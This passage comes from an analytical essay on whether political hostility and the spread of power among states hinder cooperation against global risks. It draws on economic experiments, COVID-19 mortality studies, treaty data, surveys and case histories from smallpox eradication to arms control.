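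Earlier studies give some reason for caution, because those that properly recorded the second player's choices in a trust game found no discrimination by that player against political opponents. Hostility may have grown since then, or the approaching election may have intensified it. The design may also matter, since participants in the new studies dealt with both parties in turn and could easily compare them. The United States is also an unusual case, with two dominant parties and the largest rise in affective polarisation among the rich democracies in the survey data.

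In *Political partisanship and perceived partisan threat relate to simple trust decisions*, Cassidy, Rasool and colleagues (2026) examined whether fear causes partisan distrust. In their main experiment, 200 Americans each had four points and could share them with a partner, who would receive four times as many and might return half. The partners were fictional. Some were described as wanting their party to dominate American politics for the foreseeable future, and others as wanting the parties to work together. Participants shared less with partners who wanted dominance, and the difference in how they treated the two parties was larger with those partners. This increase was small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant. An earlier study of 114 people also linked distrust to perceived threat, but it did not manipulate the threat, and programming errors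 forced the researchers to abandon part of their plan. The evidence that fear causes partisan distrust is therefore suggestive and rests mainly on one modest experiment.

None of these pairs faced a common catastrophe. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people also cooperated less with political opponents in public goods games, which are closer to the collective-risk game. But an opponent who would lose everything along with you is in a different position from one who only asks for a share of your money. A closer test would place committed partisans in the same collective-risk group, tell them who is on which side, and see whether they cooperate despite their dislike when the chance of loss is 90 per cent.

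### Conflict between groups

Hostility between groups can also increase cooperation within them. *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* (Weisel and Zultan, 2021) reviews experiments that compare two versions of a game. In one, each member of a three-person group can keep some money or contribute it for the group's benefit. In the other, the contribution brings the same benefit but also takes money from a rival group. Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef found in 1994 that the presence of a rival raised contributions from 27 to 55 per cent.

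The effect depends on whom people think the rival is threatening. Weisel and Zultan presented a conflict in two ways, with the same material consequences in each. When they presented it as a threat to the group as a whole, contributions among cooperatively minded players rose from 33 to 55 per cent, although the effect across all players was small. When they presented it as a threat to each person separately, contributions fell from 61 to 31 per cent.

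International hostility might therefore make a divided country more united. But the extra contributions in these games also harm the rival group, whereas disease control requires both sides to contribute to the same effort. A natural danger may also unite people less. Weisel and Zultan cite an experiment in which an external threat produced more cooperation when the researchers described it as coming from people than when they did not. They also cite research suggesting that after disasters, communities tend to help one another at first and then become disillusioned. They suspect that support fades as people come to see the danger as personal.

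### From players to governments

Governments differ from these players in ways that could make cooperation more or less likely. They can negotiate for years, punish cheats and pay reluctant partners, which players in the standard game could not do. But they rarely know exactly where disaster begins, and they may have to win a vote at home before they can contribute. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite research in which larger payments did not fundamentally change how people play such games, but those stakes are hardly comparable to a nation's survival.

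The 2016 experiment by Milinski and colleagues comes closest to real diplomacy. Besides the groups of six and 18, it included 15 groups of 18 people divided into six "countries" of three. One person from each country played for all three with their combined €120, while the other two watched. In the first game the researchers chose these representatives at random, and only five of the 15 groups succeeded, compared with nine of the 15 in which six people played for themselves. The representatives also gave significantly less relative to the target, so playing for others who were watching was enough to make people more competitive, even before anyone faced an election.

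After each game, the countries could re-elect or replace their representatives. Those re-elected after the first game had given less than those replaced. The fairer representatives learned to make up the difference, so results did not get steadily worse. By the third game, they did so in 10 of the 15 groups. The selfish representatives and their countries gained most, but everyone benefited when the group avoided the loss. Governments may be able to cooperate in a similar way, provided that enough of them would rather be exploited than risk a catastrophe.

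The same experiment offers a rough test of power diffusion because it compared groups of six representatives with groups of 18 independent players. Both kinds of group controlled the same total wealth and faced the same target of €360. In the first game, five of the 15 groups of each kind reached the target. By the third, ten groups of representatives and seven groups of 18 did so, with the more generous participants covering the shortfall, and the success rates did not differ significantly. Having fewer decision-makers therefore brought no clear advantage. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the representatives also had to answer to their countries, which may have cancelled out the benefit of a smaller group.

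The evidence that large numbers hinder cooperation is therefore strongest for equal players who decide for themselves, and the evidence that hostility does so is strongest for pairs of American partisans. None of these experiments varies both group size and hostility, so they can't confirm the AI race model's prediction that enmity and numbers multiply each other's effects. The experiments also let players practise. Across all 45 groups in the 2016 experiment, the success rate rose from 40 per cent in the first game to 67 per cent in the third. Governments may get several chances to improve their response to new diseases, but can't count on a second attempt after a nuclear war.

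## Statistics and opinion surveys

Unlike experimenters, researchers who study real countries have to compare places that differ in dozens of ways. COVID-19 was an unusual opportunity for them because the same virus reached almost every country within a few months. Many studies of it use excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times). Official counts of COVID-19 deaths are harder to compare because they depend on how widely each country tested and what its government reported.

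### Trust and division in European regions

*Uncooperative society, uncooperative politics or both?* (Charron, Lapuente and Rodríguez-Pose, 2022) compares deaths in 165 regions of 20 countries during the first half of 2020 with their level in the previous five years. Deaths were 5.1 per cent higher on average, but about 60 per cent higher in Madrid and 7.7 per cent lower in part of Lithuania. Differences between countries accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation. Within Italy, deaths rose by 47 per cent in Lombardy and fell by almost 4 per cent in Molise.

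Between 500 and 600 people in each region rated, from 1 to 10, how much they trusted the national parliament and other people in their area. Charron and colleagues measured polarisation among citizens as the gap in trust in parliament between government and opposition supporters. They measured polarisation among politicians using expert ratings of how far apart the parties stood on economic policy, social values and the European Union.

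The study also measured how fragmented each parliament was, using the formula 1 − Σv², where v is each party's share of the seats. A parliament with three equal parties scores 0.67, and one with six equal parties scores 0.83. This measure comes closest in the study to testing the effect of the number of actors separately from the hostility between them, though the actors are parties, not states.

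The estimates adjust for life expectancy, income, population density, road access, temperature, hospital beds and quality of government, and they allow each country its own starting level. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Difference between regions | Change in excess deaths (percentage points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| One point more trust in parliament | −5.4 | −8.1 to −2.8 |
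| One point more trust in other people | −5.4 | −8.3 to −2.6 |
| One point wider gap in trust between political camps | +2.2 | −0.2 to +4.6 |
| Six equal parties instead of three | −1.7 | −4.7 to +1.3 |
| Parties one point further apart on economic policy | +0.2 | −1.3 to +1.8 |
| Parties one point further apart on the EU | −1.5 | −3.0 to −0.1 |

The evidence that trust matters is much stronger than the evidence that polarisation does. Even with both kinds of trust in the same model, a point more of each goes with 2.9 and 4.4 points fewer excess deaths. The figure for the gap between camps comes from that same model, but it was only 1.2 in a model without trust in other people, which could easily be due to chance. There is no sign that having more parties led to more deaths, but the range is too wide to rule out a modest effect.

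Charron and colleagues conclude that regions whose parties were more divided over European integration had more deaths, and they treat this as evidence that populism did harm. But their published coefficients are negative, which would mean fewer deaths. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the result can't support either side.

Protests in Madrid in 2020 are a good illustration of how hostility might affect behaviour. In May, right-wing voters in wealthy areas protested against restrictions imposed by the left-wing national government. In September, left-wing voters in poorer districts protested against partial lockdowns ordered by the conservative regional government. Each camp objected to restrictions imposed by the other, which looks more like affective polarisation than a settled disagreement about public health.

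The study covers only the first wave, when much depended on where the virus arrived first. Northern Italy had little warning, while regions hit a few weeks later could learn from its experience. Adjusting for roads and population density removes only part of the effect of this luck.

### Party and mortality in the United States

Studying individuals can avoid some of the problems of comparing regions. In *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) linked 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to voter records from 2017. They used the two years before the pandemic to estimate how many people in each county, party and age group would normally have died each week. They compared Republicans and Democrats of the same age in the same state.

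Until the end of March 2021, the adjusted excess death rate was 0.9 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. From April, when every adult in both states could get a vaccine, it was 7.7 points higher among Republicans, with a range of 6.0 to 9.3. Before adjustment, deaths were 25.8 per cent above normal among Republicans and 18.1 per cent among Democrats.

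Wallace and colleagues describe the later gap as a 43 per cent higher excess death rate among Republicans than among Democrats. That figure covers only deaths above the normal level. Relative to normal, Republicans' total deaths were about 6.5 per cent higher than Democrats'. This gap is smaller because most deaths in any year have nothing to do with a pandemic.

The timing is the best evidence that attitudes to vaccination mattered. If Republicans had simply been in worse health, a gap should have appeared in the first year as well. The gap was also larger in counties where fewer people had been vaccinated. But the researchers didn't know which individuals had been vaccinated, and they couldn't adjust for illness, income, race or health insurance, any of which could have mattered more once the Delta variant spread. The gap was mainly in Ohio, and among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had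 the higher excess death rate.

County data show a different pattern in the first year. According to *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*, the virus at first hit Democratic-leaning cities with many international connections. Between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had up to three times the death rate of Democratic-leaning counties, even after adjustment for social vulnerability. Local policy can raise deaths in both parties without creating a gap between their death rates, because Democrats and Republicans in the same county are exposed to much the same infected neighbours. The county data therefore need not contradict the findings from Florida and Ohio.

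*The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* reports that ideology became a better predictor of Americans' health during the 2010s, before the pandemic, but its link with mortality became consistently significant only after 2020. Some of the later difference in deaths may therefore result from earlier differences in health.

These American studies suggest that party loyalty influenced who took precautions, but none of them compares a polarised country with a less polarised one. A country can have wide differences in vaccination without much hostility between parties. To estimate how many deaths polarisation caused, researchers would need to know how Republicans and Democrats would have behaved if they had disliked each other less.

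### Age, trust and capable government

International comparisons can include countries with very different levels of division, but they are more vulnerable to confounding, where a third factor produces a misleading link between two others. Age is the most obvious such factor. Suppose a tenth of the people in each of two countries catch the virus. If it kills 0.3 per cent of those infected in the younger country and 1.2 per cent in the older one, there will be 300 and 1,200 deaths per million people respectively. If the older country also happens to be more polarised, a careless analyst would blame polarisation for quadrupling the death rate.

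*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) analysed infections per person separately from the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, in 177 countries. It adjusted infections for season, altitude, income, population density and likely earlier exposure to similar viruses, and the fatality ratio for age and several health risks. It then tested whether 28 features of health systems, governments and societies were associated with the adjusted results. Age alone explained about 47 per cent of the differences in the fatality ratio.

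Higher trust was associated with fewer infections but not with a lower fatality ratio. Trust in other people explained 16.5 per cent of the differences in infections between countries, and trust in government explained 7.4 per cent. If these links are causal, raising trust in other people to Denmark's level in every country below it would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections worldwide by September 2021, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13 per cent.

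Those very large numbers deserve caution. Bollyky and colleagues say their study was not designed to establish causes. They estimated infections from deaths, hospital records and antibody surveys, and the results are unreliable for some countries. They also tested each of the 28 features separately, so the figure for trust may include the effects of features that tend to accompany it. In their data, low trust in other people was closely related to income inequality and government corruption.

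Government capacity is another possible confounder, because a competent government may both earn its citizens' trust and control a disease well. The effect of competence would then be mistaken for an effect of trust. Bollyky and colleagues found no significant link between government effectiveness and either outcome, which makes this explanation less likely, although less corrupt countries did have fewer infections. Standard ratings of pandemic preparedness didn't predict the outcomes either. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* re-examined preparedness with data from 59 countries up to 2024, and analysed advanced and emerging economies separately to avoid confusing preparedness with wealth.

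*Government Reactions, Citizens’ Responses, and COVID-19 around the World* also found fewer deaths in countries with more trust in government. Its model includes income, political culture, the electoral process and past experience of pandemics, but not age. Because age strongly affects the fatality ratio, the true effect of trust could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

Trust is hard to adjust for because polarisation may raise excess deaths partly by lowering trust. Suppose opposition supporters in a region lower their rating of parliament from 5 to 3, while government supporters stay at 5. If the two camps are equal in size, the gap widens by two points and average trust falls by one. On the estimates for European regions, the wider gap would add 4.4 points to excess deaths and the lower average would add 2.9. A study that counted only the gap would miss the 2.9 points. But if trust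 fell for some other reason, such as a corruption scandal, it would be wrong to blame polarisation for the lower average.

A populist leader could also divide a country and manage a disease badly for unrelated reasons. *How populists fuel polarization and fail their response to COVID-19* therefore uses mediation analysis, which tries to separate deaths that populist government causes through polarisation from those it causes in other ways. In the *Lancet* study, neither infections nor the fatality ratio was significantly linked to whether a country's elected leader had run a populist campaign. The study's 28 features did not include polarisation, so it did not test whether polarised countries did worse.

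The data from Europe and the *Lancet* study suggest that more trusting societies coped better, at least on average. Some commentators had expected distrust to help. *Covid-19*, an article on the same question, describes the argument that people who don't trust their neighbours to wash their hands will stand further away from them.

### From deaths at home to cooperation abroad

Even a perfect estimate of how many deaths polarisation caused within countries would be only indirect evidence about cooperation between them. Wearing a mask or accepting a vaccine requires no agreement with a foreign government. A country can also act alone to protect its own people, for instance by closing its borders or buying up vaccines before others can. China had the lowest estimated infection rate in the *Lancet* study, about one per 1,000 people, but a low rate at home doesn't show how much a government shared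 with other countries.

Domestic division can still weaken a weakest-link good without any failure of diplomacy, because an outbreak that one country fails to control can spread to others. A government that can't persuade its own citizens to follow a rule may also be unable to keep an international promise to enforce it, which is another form of Putnam's involuntary defection. The COVID-19 studies support this part of the argument, but studies of treaties are needed to show whether division stops governments from making the promise in the first place.

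### Treaties and withdrawals

A statistical test of whether concentrated power produces more cooperation first needs a measure of concentration. A common one, for n great powers that hold shares s of their combined resources, is

C = √[(Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)].

C is 0 when all the powers are equal and 1 when one of them has everything. If one of five powers has 60 per cent and the others have 10 per cent each, C is 0.5. But C is 0 for two equal powers as well as for five, so it measures inequality between powers, not their number.

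Edward Mansfield used this kind of measure in *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade* (1992). He found that trade made up a larger share of world output when concentration was high or low than when it was intermediate. A dominant state may keep markets open, as hegemonic stability theory claims, while states of similar size may gain little from tariffs because none has much power over world prices. In a companion study from the same year, he found that wars between major powers were most frequent at intermediate levels of concentration.

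If the pattern holds, a decline from dominance is dangerous for a time, but a further spread of power could make the world safer. The evidence for this pattern covers only a few distributions of power, because the ranking of the great powers changes slowly. A hundred years of data under one stable distribution are closer to one observation than to a hundred. Trade is also a different problem from controlling pathogens or weapons, so the pattern may not apply to them.

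Treaty counts give little support to the idea that American dominance made agreement easy. *When Structures Become Shackles* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2014) reports that states deposited about 35 new multilateral treaties with the United Nations in each decade from the 1950s, but only 20 in the decade after 2000, when the United States was still by far the most powerful country. Part of the decline may be harmless, because existing treaties already covered many subjects and governments were turning to informal agreements. A count also gives a treaty that changes nothing the same weight as one that abolishes a class of weapons, and Barrett's model predicts that the shallowest treaties will attract the most members.

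In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals, or roughly three a year. States were more likely to leave when their preferences differed from those of other members, and when other members had left. Nationalism at home was not the main driver. These findings support the argument about international polarisation better than the one about domestic polarisation. But nationalism is not the same as a divided electorate, and the data end before the recent American withdrawals, so they may miss a change.

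Ratification rates can hide the effect of polarisation because governments choose which treaties to submit. Suppose a president negotiates 20 treaties, sends them all to the Senate and wins approval for 16, a success rate of 80 per cent. A later president negotiates 20 similar treaties but faces a more hostile Senate that would approve only eight. If this president submits those eight and one doubtful treaty, which the Senate rejects, the success rate rises to 89 per cent, although half as many treaties pass. A convincing test would include the treaties that governments held back or never tried to negotiate, and the agreements that presidents made without the Senate.

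### What the public and experts expect

Surveys can show whether people in different countries want governments to work on the same problems, but not whether cooperation is failing. The Munich Security Index polls about 1,000 people in each of eleven countries (the G7 members plus Brazil, India, China and South Africa). Respondents rate many risks to their own country, including other states, on questions such as how severe each risk would be and how imminent it is.

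In the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2025* (2025), people in both the G7 and the other four countries surveyed were very worried about cyberattacks, economic crises and environmental threats, several of the concerns that might bring governments together. They were divided over which governments were dangerous. Since 2021, Russia and Iran had risen more than any other risk in the G7, while China had fallen 16 places in the other four countries' ranking of risks.

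A year later there was less common ground. According to Kekst CNC (2026), which produces the index with the conference, people in the G7 worried most about cyberattacks, economic or financial crises and disinformation, while people in the other four countries worried most about climate change, extreme weather and inequality. People in the G7 increasingly saw China as a risk, and concern about the United States was also growing.

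Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index* (2026) reports that Russia fell from second to eighth in the G7's ranking of 32 risks. A risk can fall in a ranking just because others have risen, so this does not necessarily mean that people there fear Russia less.

The two groups could still make a deal despite their different priorities, trading help on cyberattacks for help on the climate. But each would have to trust the other to deliver, and the index suggests substantial suspicion between them.

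In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), 68 per cent of respondents expected a "multipolar or fragmented order" over the next decade, four points more than a year earlier. Dawn's *Geo-economic confrontation emerges as top risk for 2026* gives the fuller wording of this answer, in which middle and great powers "contest, set and enforce regional rules and norms". The World Economic Forum collected the answers between 12 August and 22 September 2025 from its network of people in business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society. The respondents were not a random sample of experts or of the public, so the four-point rise may partly reflect who replied.

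The wording is a bigger problem, because someone who expects five powers to cooperate smoothly and someone who expects the world to split into hostile blocs could both choose "multipolar or fragmented". The survey therefore can't show whether experts expect more powers, more hostility or both. Bunde and Eisentraut also combine these two ideas in the term "multipolarization", but they discuss them separately.

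The World Economic Forum survey's questions about particular risks are clearer. When asked which risk was most likely to trigger a global crisis in 2026, 18 per cent of respondents chose geoeconomic confrontation, such as the use of trade and finance as weapons, and 14 per cent chose armed conflict involving states. Both answers concern hostility more than the number of powers.

Cooperation has so far continued despite rivalry on this scale. The Munich Security Conference's *Under Destruction* (2026) reports that the United States used economic coercion in 2025 to secure bilateral trade deals, and that China continued to distort markets. But trade held up better than expected, and smaller coalitions found new ways to cooperate within World Trade Organization law.

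### Public opinion on AI rules

American voters are less divided on AI than their politics might suggest. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed about 3,100 adults in April and May 2025 for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. Eighty per cent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred developing AI as fast as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Support for the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among Republicans.

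*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Seventy per cent thought that AI needed regulation, and about three quarters wanted international laws on it.

The parties differ more over who should be in charge. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively (*How People Around the World View AI*). Among about 3,600 Americans, 54 per cent of Republicans did, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. Democrats were keener on rules but had less trust in the government that would write them, which was then Republican. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 37 per cent trusted the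 United States and 27 per cent trusted China, the two countries that any agreement on the most advanced systems would need.

Broad support for rules can also conceal disagreement about what they should be. Suppose 80 per cent of voters want stricter rules, but half of them would accept only a licence for powerful systems and the other half only a duty to publish safety tests. Each proposal then has 40 per cent support, and either would lose to the status quo. Pollsters can't detect this split by asking about "rules" in general. Such questions also rarely mention drawbacks, such as higher prices or a rival country taking the lead, which opponents would raise as soon as a real bill appeared.

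Politicians may ignore a clear majority if few people choose a candidate or party based on the issue. A voter who favours AI rules but chooses a party for its tax policy gives that party no reason to act on AI, while a company that expects to lose billions from those rules has a strong reason to lobby against them. In the United States, a bill must also pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so hostility between the parties can block it, much as it can block a treaty.

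## Case histories under two, one and many great powers

Case histories can show what governments hoped to gain from an agreement and why they refused one. The table sorts eight cases by the number of great powers at the time, the relations between those powers and the type of problem. The last column gives a reason for the result that doesn't depend on the number of powers or the hostility between them.

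| Case | Great powers and their relations | Type of problem | Result | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication, 1958–80 | Two, hostile | Weakest-link | Success | A cheap, durable vaccine |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Two, hostile | Weakest-link (restraint) | Only nine nuclear-armed states today | Alliances and the cost of a bomb |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Two, improving | Total effort | Success | Low cost and available substitutes |
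| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | One, limited hostility | Total effort | United States stayed out | High cost |
| Test-ban treaty, 1999 | One, limited hostility | Weakest-link (restraint) | Not in force, though tests are rare | Doubts about verification |
| Bioweapons verification, 2001 | One, limited hostility | Weakest-link (restraint) | No agreement | Verification very difficult |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Two or more, worsening | Total effort | Wide membership, voluntary targets | Cheaper clean energy |
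| Nuclear limits after New START, 2026 | Two or three, hostile | Restraint by a few large powers | No binding limits | Very unequal arsenals |

Eight cases are too few to measure how much each feature matters. If the number of powers, hostility, cost, technology and ease of verification can each be high or low, there are 32 possible combinations, and eight cases cover at most a quarter of them. The cases also aren't independent, since the United States has a leading part in all of them. But a single success between enemies disproves the claim that enemies can't cooperate, and two cases that are alike in most respects can help narrow down why their outcomes differed.

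### Smallpox

The first proposal to eradicate smallpox worldwide failed. The director general of the World Health Organization (WHO) made it in 1953, but the United States thought it too expensive and complicated, and the Soviet Union had left the organisation in protest, according to the Science History Institute's *Political Ills*.

The Soviet Union returned in 1958, and its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, made a similar proposal. *A Pox on Your Narrative*, by the historian Erez Manela, explains what each superpower stood to gain. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year across its borders with countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. A worldwide campaign would cost less than vaccinating against imported cases for ever. It would also challenge American leadership in world health, since the United States was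 paying for a campaign against malaria in which the Soviet Union had no role. Moscow promised 25 million doses of vaccine a year.

American delegates showed little interest in the smallpox programme for seven years, and it had only a handful of staff. By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. President Lyndon Johnson wanted an inexpensive and uncontroversial way to show that the United States cooperated with others, so he backed the smallpox campaign. American officials told internationalists that such health programmes would rise above the Cold War, and told anti-communists that they would help to win it. The American and Soviet governments both gained from eradicating smallpox, so they did not need to share a motive or trust each other much.

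Even so, the WHO's assembly approved the plan in 1966 by only two votes. In *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), Donald Henderson, the American who ran the campaign, says that many countries doubted eradication was possible or did not want to pay more. He credits the support of 18 West African countries, which were about to receive American help with vaccination, with making approval certain. Most of these countries had recently become independent, so the spread of power through decolonisation supplied votes for joint action.

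The smallpox campaign began in earnest in 1967, when the disease was still killing about two million people a year. The United States provided much of the outside money and the Soviet Union most of the vaccine. Manela describes how Henderson protected this arrangement by giving the Soviet Union credit for the idea and dealing quietly with defects in its vaccine. But the countries where smallpox was still spreading contributed more money than the donors, $200 million compared with $98 million, according to the Center for Global Development. *Re-assessing the Foundations* adds that the countries of the Americas had already voted for a regional campaign in 1950.

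CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* argues that the Cold War first prevented cooperation and later drove it. If so, hostility alone can't explain the result. There are also strong technical reasons for the success. Smallpox had no animal host, and almost everyone who could spread it had a visible rash. The freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat, and a new forked needle, which a worker could learn to use in 15 minutes, needed only a quarter of the usual dose. The malaria campaign took place under the same two rival powers, but mosquitoes became resistant to insecticide, and even a willing and generous superpower could not make the campaign succeed.

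Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, estimates that the benefits of eradicating smallpox were more than 400 times the cost, but notes that raising the money was still difficult. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

### Nuclear and biological weapons in the Cold War

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also served both superpowers. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return they received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to prevent West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. The United States wanted fewer nuclear states in general, but also wanted to keep its own bombs on allied territory, which the treaty allowed as long as they stayed under American control.

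In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them now, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. This is some of the better evidence that concentrated power can help. Each superpower could put pressure on its own allies, as the United States did when it persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes. But an ally's protection also gave countries less reason to want a bomb, and building one was expensive, so the treaty was not the only reason so few countries have them.

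The superpowers asked more of other states than of themselves. Between 1968 and the mid-1980s the Soviet nuclear stockpile roughly quadrupled, and the world total rose from just under 40,000 warheads to more than 60,000. Preventing new nuclear states gave both superpowers an advantage over everyone else, but when it came to cutting their own arsenals, each had to worry about what the other might keep.

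The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. It co-sponsored the treaty, which opened for signature in 1972, then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and it was 1992 before President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist who defected that year, said the programme had also turned smallpox into a weapon. Eradication had made such a weapon more dangerous, because countries no longer vaccinated against the disease. According to the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, Zhdanov himself chaired the weapons programme's scientific council in its early years.

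In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, Lev Sandakhchiev acknowledged that the superpowers suspected each other of misusing smallpox research while they were cooperating on eradication. But he wrote that there were many technical reasons to consider the virus a low-priority weapon threat. He had an obvious reason to play down the threat, because he directed Vector, the Siberian institute where Alibek said much of the smallpox work took place.

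Hostility between governments does more damage when cheating is easy to hide. The same two governments were involved in the eradication campaign, often in the same years. Anyone could see whether smallpox cases were falling, and a country that vaccinated its people was safer whatever its rival did. A secret laboratory was much harder to detect, and a government that gave up its weapons could not know whether its rival had done the same.

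The Non-Proliferation Treaty still has around 190 members. They meet every few years to review it, and adopt a final document only if nobody objects. They agreed on one in 2000 and 2010, but not in 2005 or at any of the last three conferences. As the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports, the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2026 the United States insisted on criticism of Iran that Iran would not accept.

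The membership barely changed between 2010 and 2015, so the number of countries can't explain why agreement stopped. Hostility is a better explanation for 2022 and 2026, but not the only one. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war in Iran and the five recognised nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously.

### The Montreal Protocol

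The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. Governments soon tightened this to a complete phase-out. Every country in the UN eventually joined.

The ban on trade was one of several features that made such wide participation stable. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the agreement, or later sell CFCs to them, and they restricted imports of products containing CFCs. A country that stayed out to keep its refrigerator factories running would therefore have lost many of its foreign customers. This is the mechanism in Barrett's model of trade bans.

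The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 governments created a fund to pay the additional cost of switching. Trade bans alone might have forced these countries to choose between expensive substitutes and exclusion. The fund's initial budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. The offer of funding brought both countries in by 1992. Had they stayed out, they could have undone everyone else's cuts.

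The small number of producers also made agreement easier. DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and most of the rest came from a few firms in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union. Governments had to regulate perhaps two dozen companies rather than millions of drivers and farmers. These companies could also develop substitutes, and once regulation looked likely, a manufacturer with a good substitute could gain from a worldwide ban on CFCs.

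Relations between the superpowers were improving when countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but the agreement did not depend on goodwill between them. It gave the Soviet Union an exemption to finish certain factories already in its five-year plan. American politics did not obstruct the treaty, which the Senate approved by 83 votes to 0.

The low cost of the cuts relative to their benefits explains much of this. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. A government that gains this much by acting alone has little need to trust others to act. Other countries' participation raised the estimated benefit to about $3.6 trillion.

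Verification was also fairly easy because CFCs can be detected in the air, whereas nobody has an equivalent way to find a hidden pathogen laboratory. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

The protocol has also survived greater polarisation. In 2022 the US Senate approved an amendment to it that phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a later generation of refrigerants that warm the climate. The vote was 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. American manufacturers already sold replacements, and staying out would eventually have restricted their trade. A divided legislature could still approve a climate treaty when influential businesses in both parties' states wanted it.

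### One dominant power

In the decade after the Soviet collapse, the United States had no equal and could have paid a large share of the cost of almost any agreement. It used its position to obtain some treaties but blocked or abandoned others, which suggests that concentrated power alone does not make joint action easy.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would prohibit all nuclear explosions. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected it, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against, short of the 67 needed. Only four Republicans supported it. Senators asked whether other countries could hide small tests and whether American weapons would remain reliable without testing.

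Partisan hostility probably made the defeat worse. The House of Representatives had impeached President Bill Clinton less than a year earlier. Sixty-two senators from both parties had signed a letter asking for the vote to be postponed, but it went ahead. A delay might have prevented the rejection, although it would not necessarily have produced 67 votes.

American approval would not have been enough to bring the treaty into force. All 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear reactors must ratify it, so each of them has a veto. Nine, including China, India and Iran, have not ratified it or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn their ratification. Even so, governments have mostly behaved as if the ban were in force. Since 1998 North Korea has been the only country to carry out a confirmed nuclear explosion, although the United States now accuses China of having resumed testing.

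In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American negotiators argued that inspectors would not catch determined cheats and might expose defence research and trade secrets. Other governments could have continued without the United States, but the talks collapsed. The Clinton administration had also been lukewarm about the draft, so the change of party in the White House does not fully explain the rejection.

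In April 1997, under a Democratic president, the Republican-controlled US Senate voted 74 to 26 to approve ratification of a treaty that bans chemical weapons and allows international inspections. American chemical companies supported it, partly because the treaty restricts trade with non-members, and staying out could have cost them as much as $600 million a year in exports. Drug and biotechnology companies had no similar reason to support inspections for biological weapons. These inspections are also harder to carry out, because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon and may need very little of a pathogen to start.

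As a result, the chemical treaty had far more institutional capacity than the biological one. Rhodes and Kemp report that the organisation responsible for the chemical treaty had about 500 staff and an annual budget of around €70 million, while a unit of three people supported the biological treaty. The United States accepted inspections under the chemical treaty and rejected those proposed for the biological one, although the number of great powers was the same both times. Differences in verification and commercial interests explain this contrast better than polarity does.

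A dominant power can therefore be the obstacle, and its strength may be part of the reason. A country that expects its own intelligence services and armed forces to protect it has less need of an imperfect treaty, and it may also have more secrets to guard. But even a dominant United States could not veto everything, as the history of the Kyoto Protocol shows.

### From Kyoto to Paris

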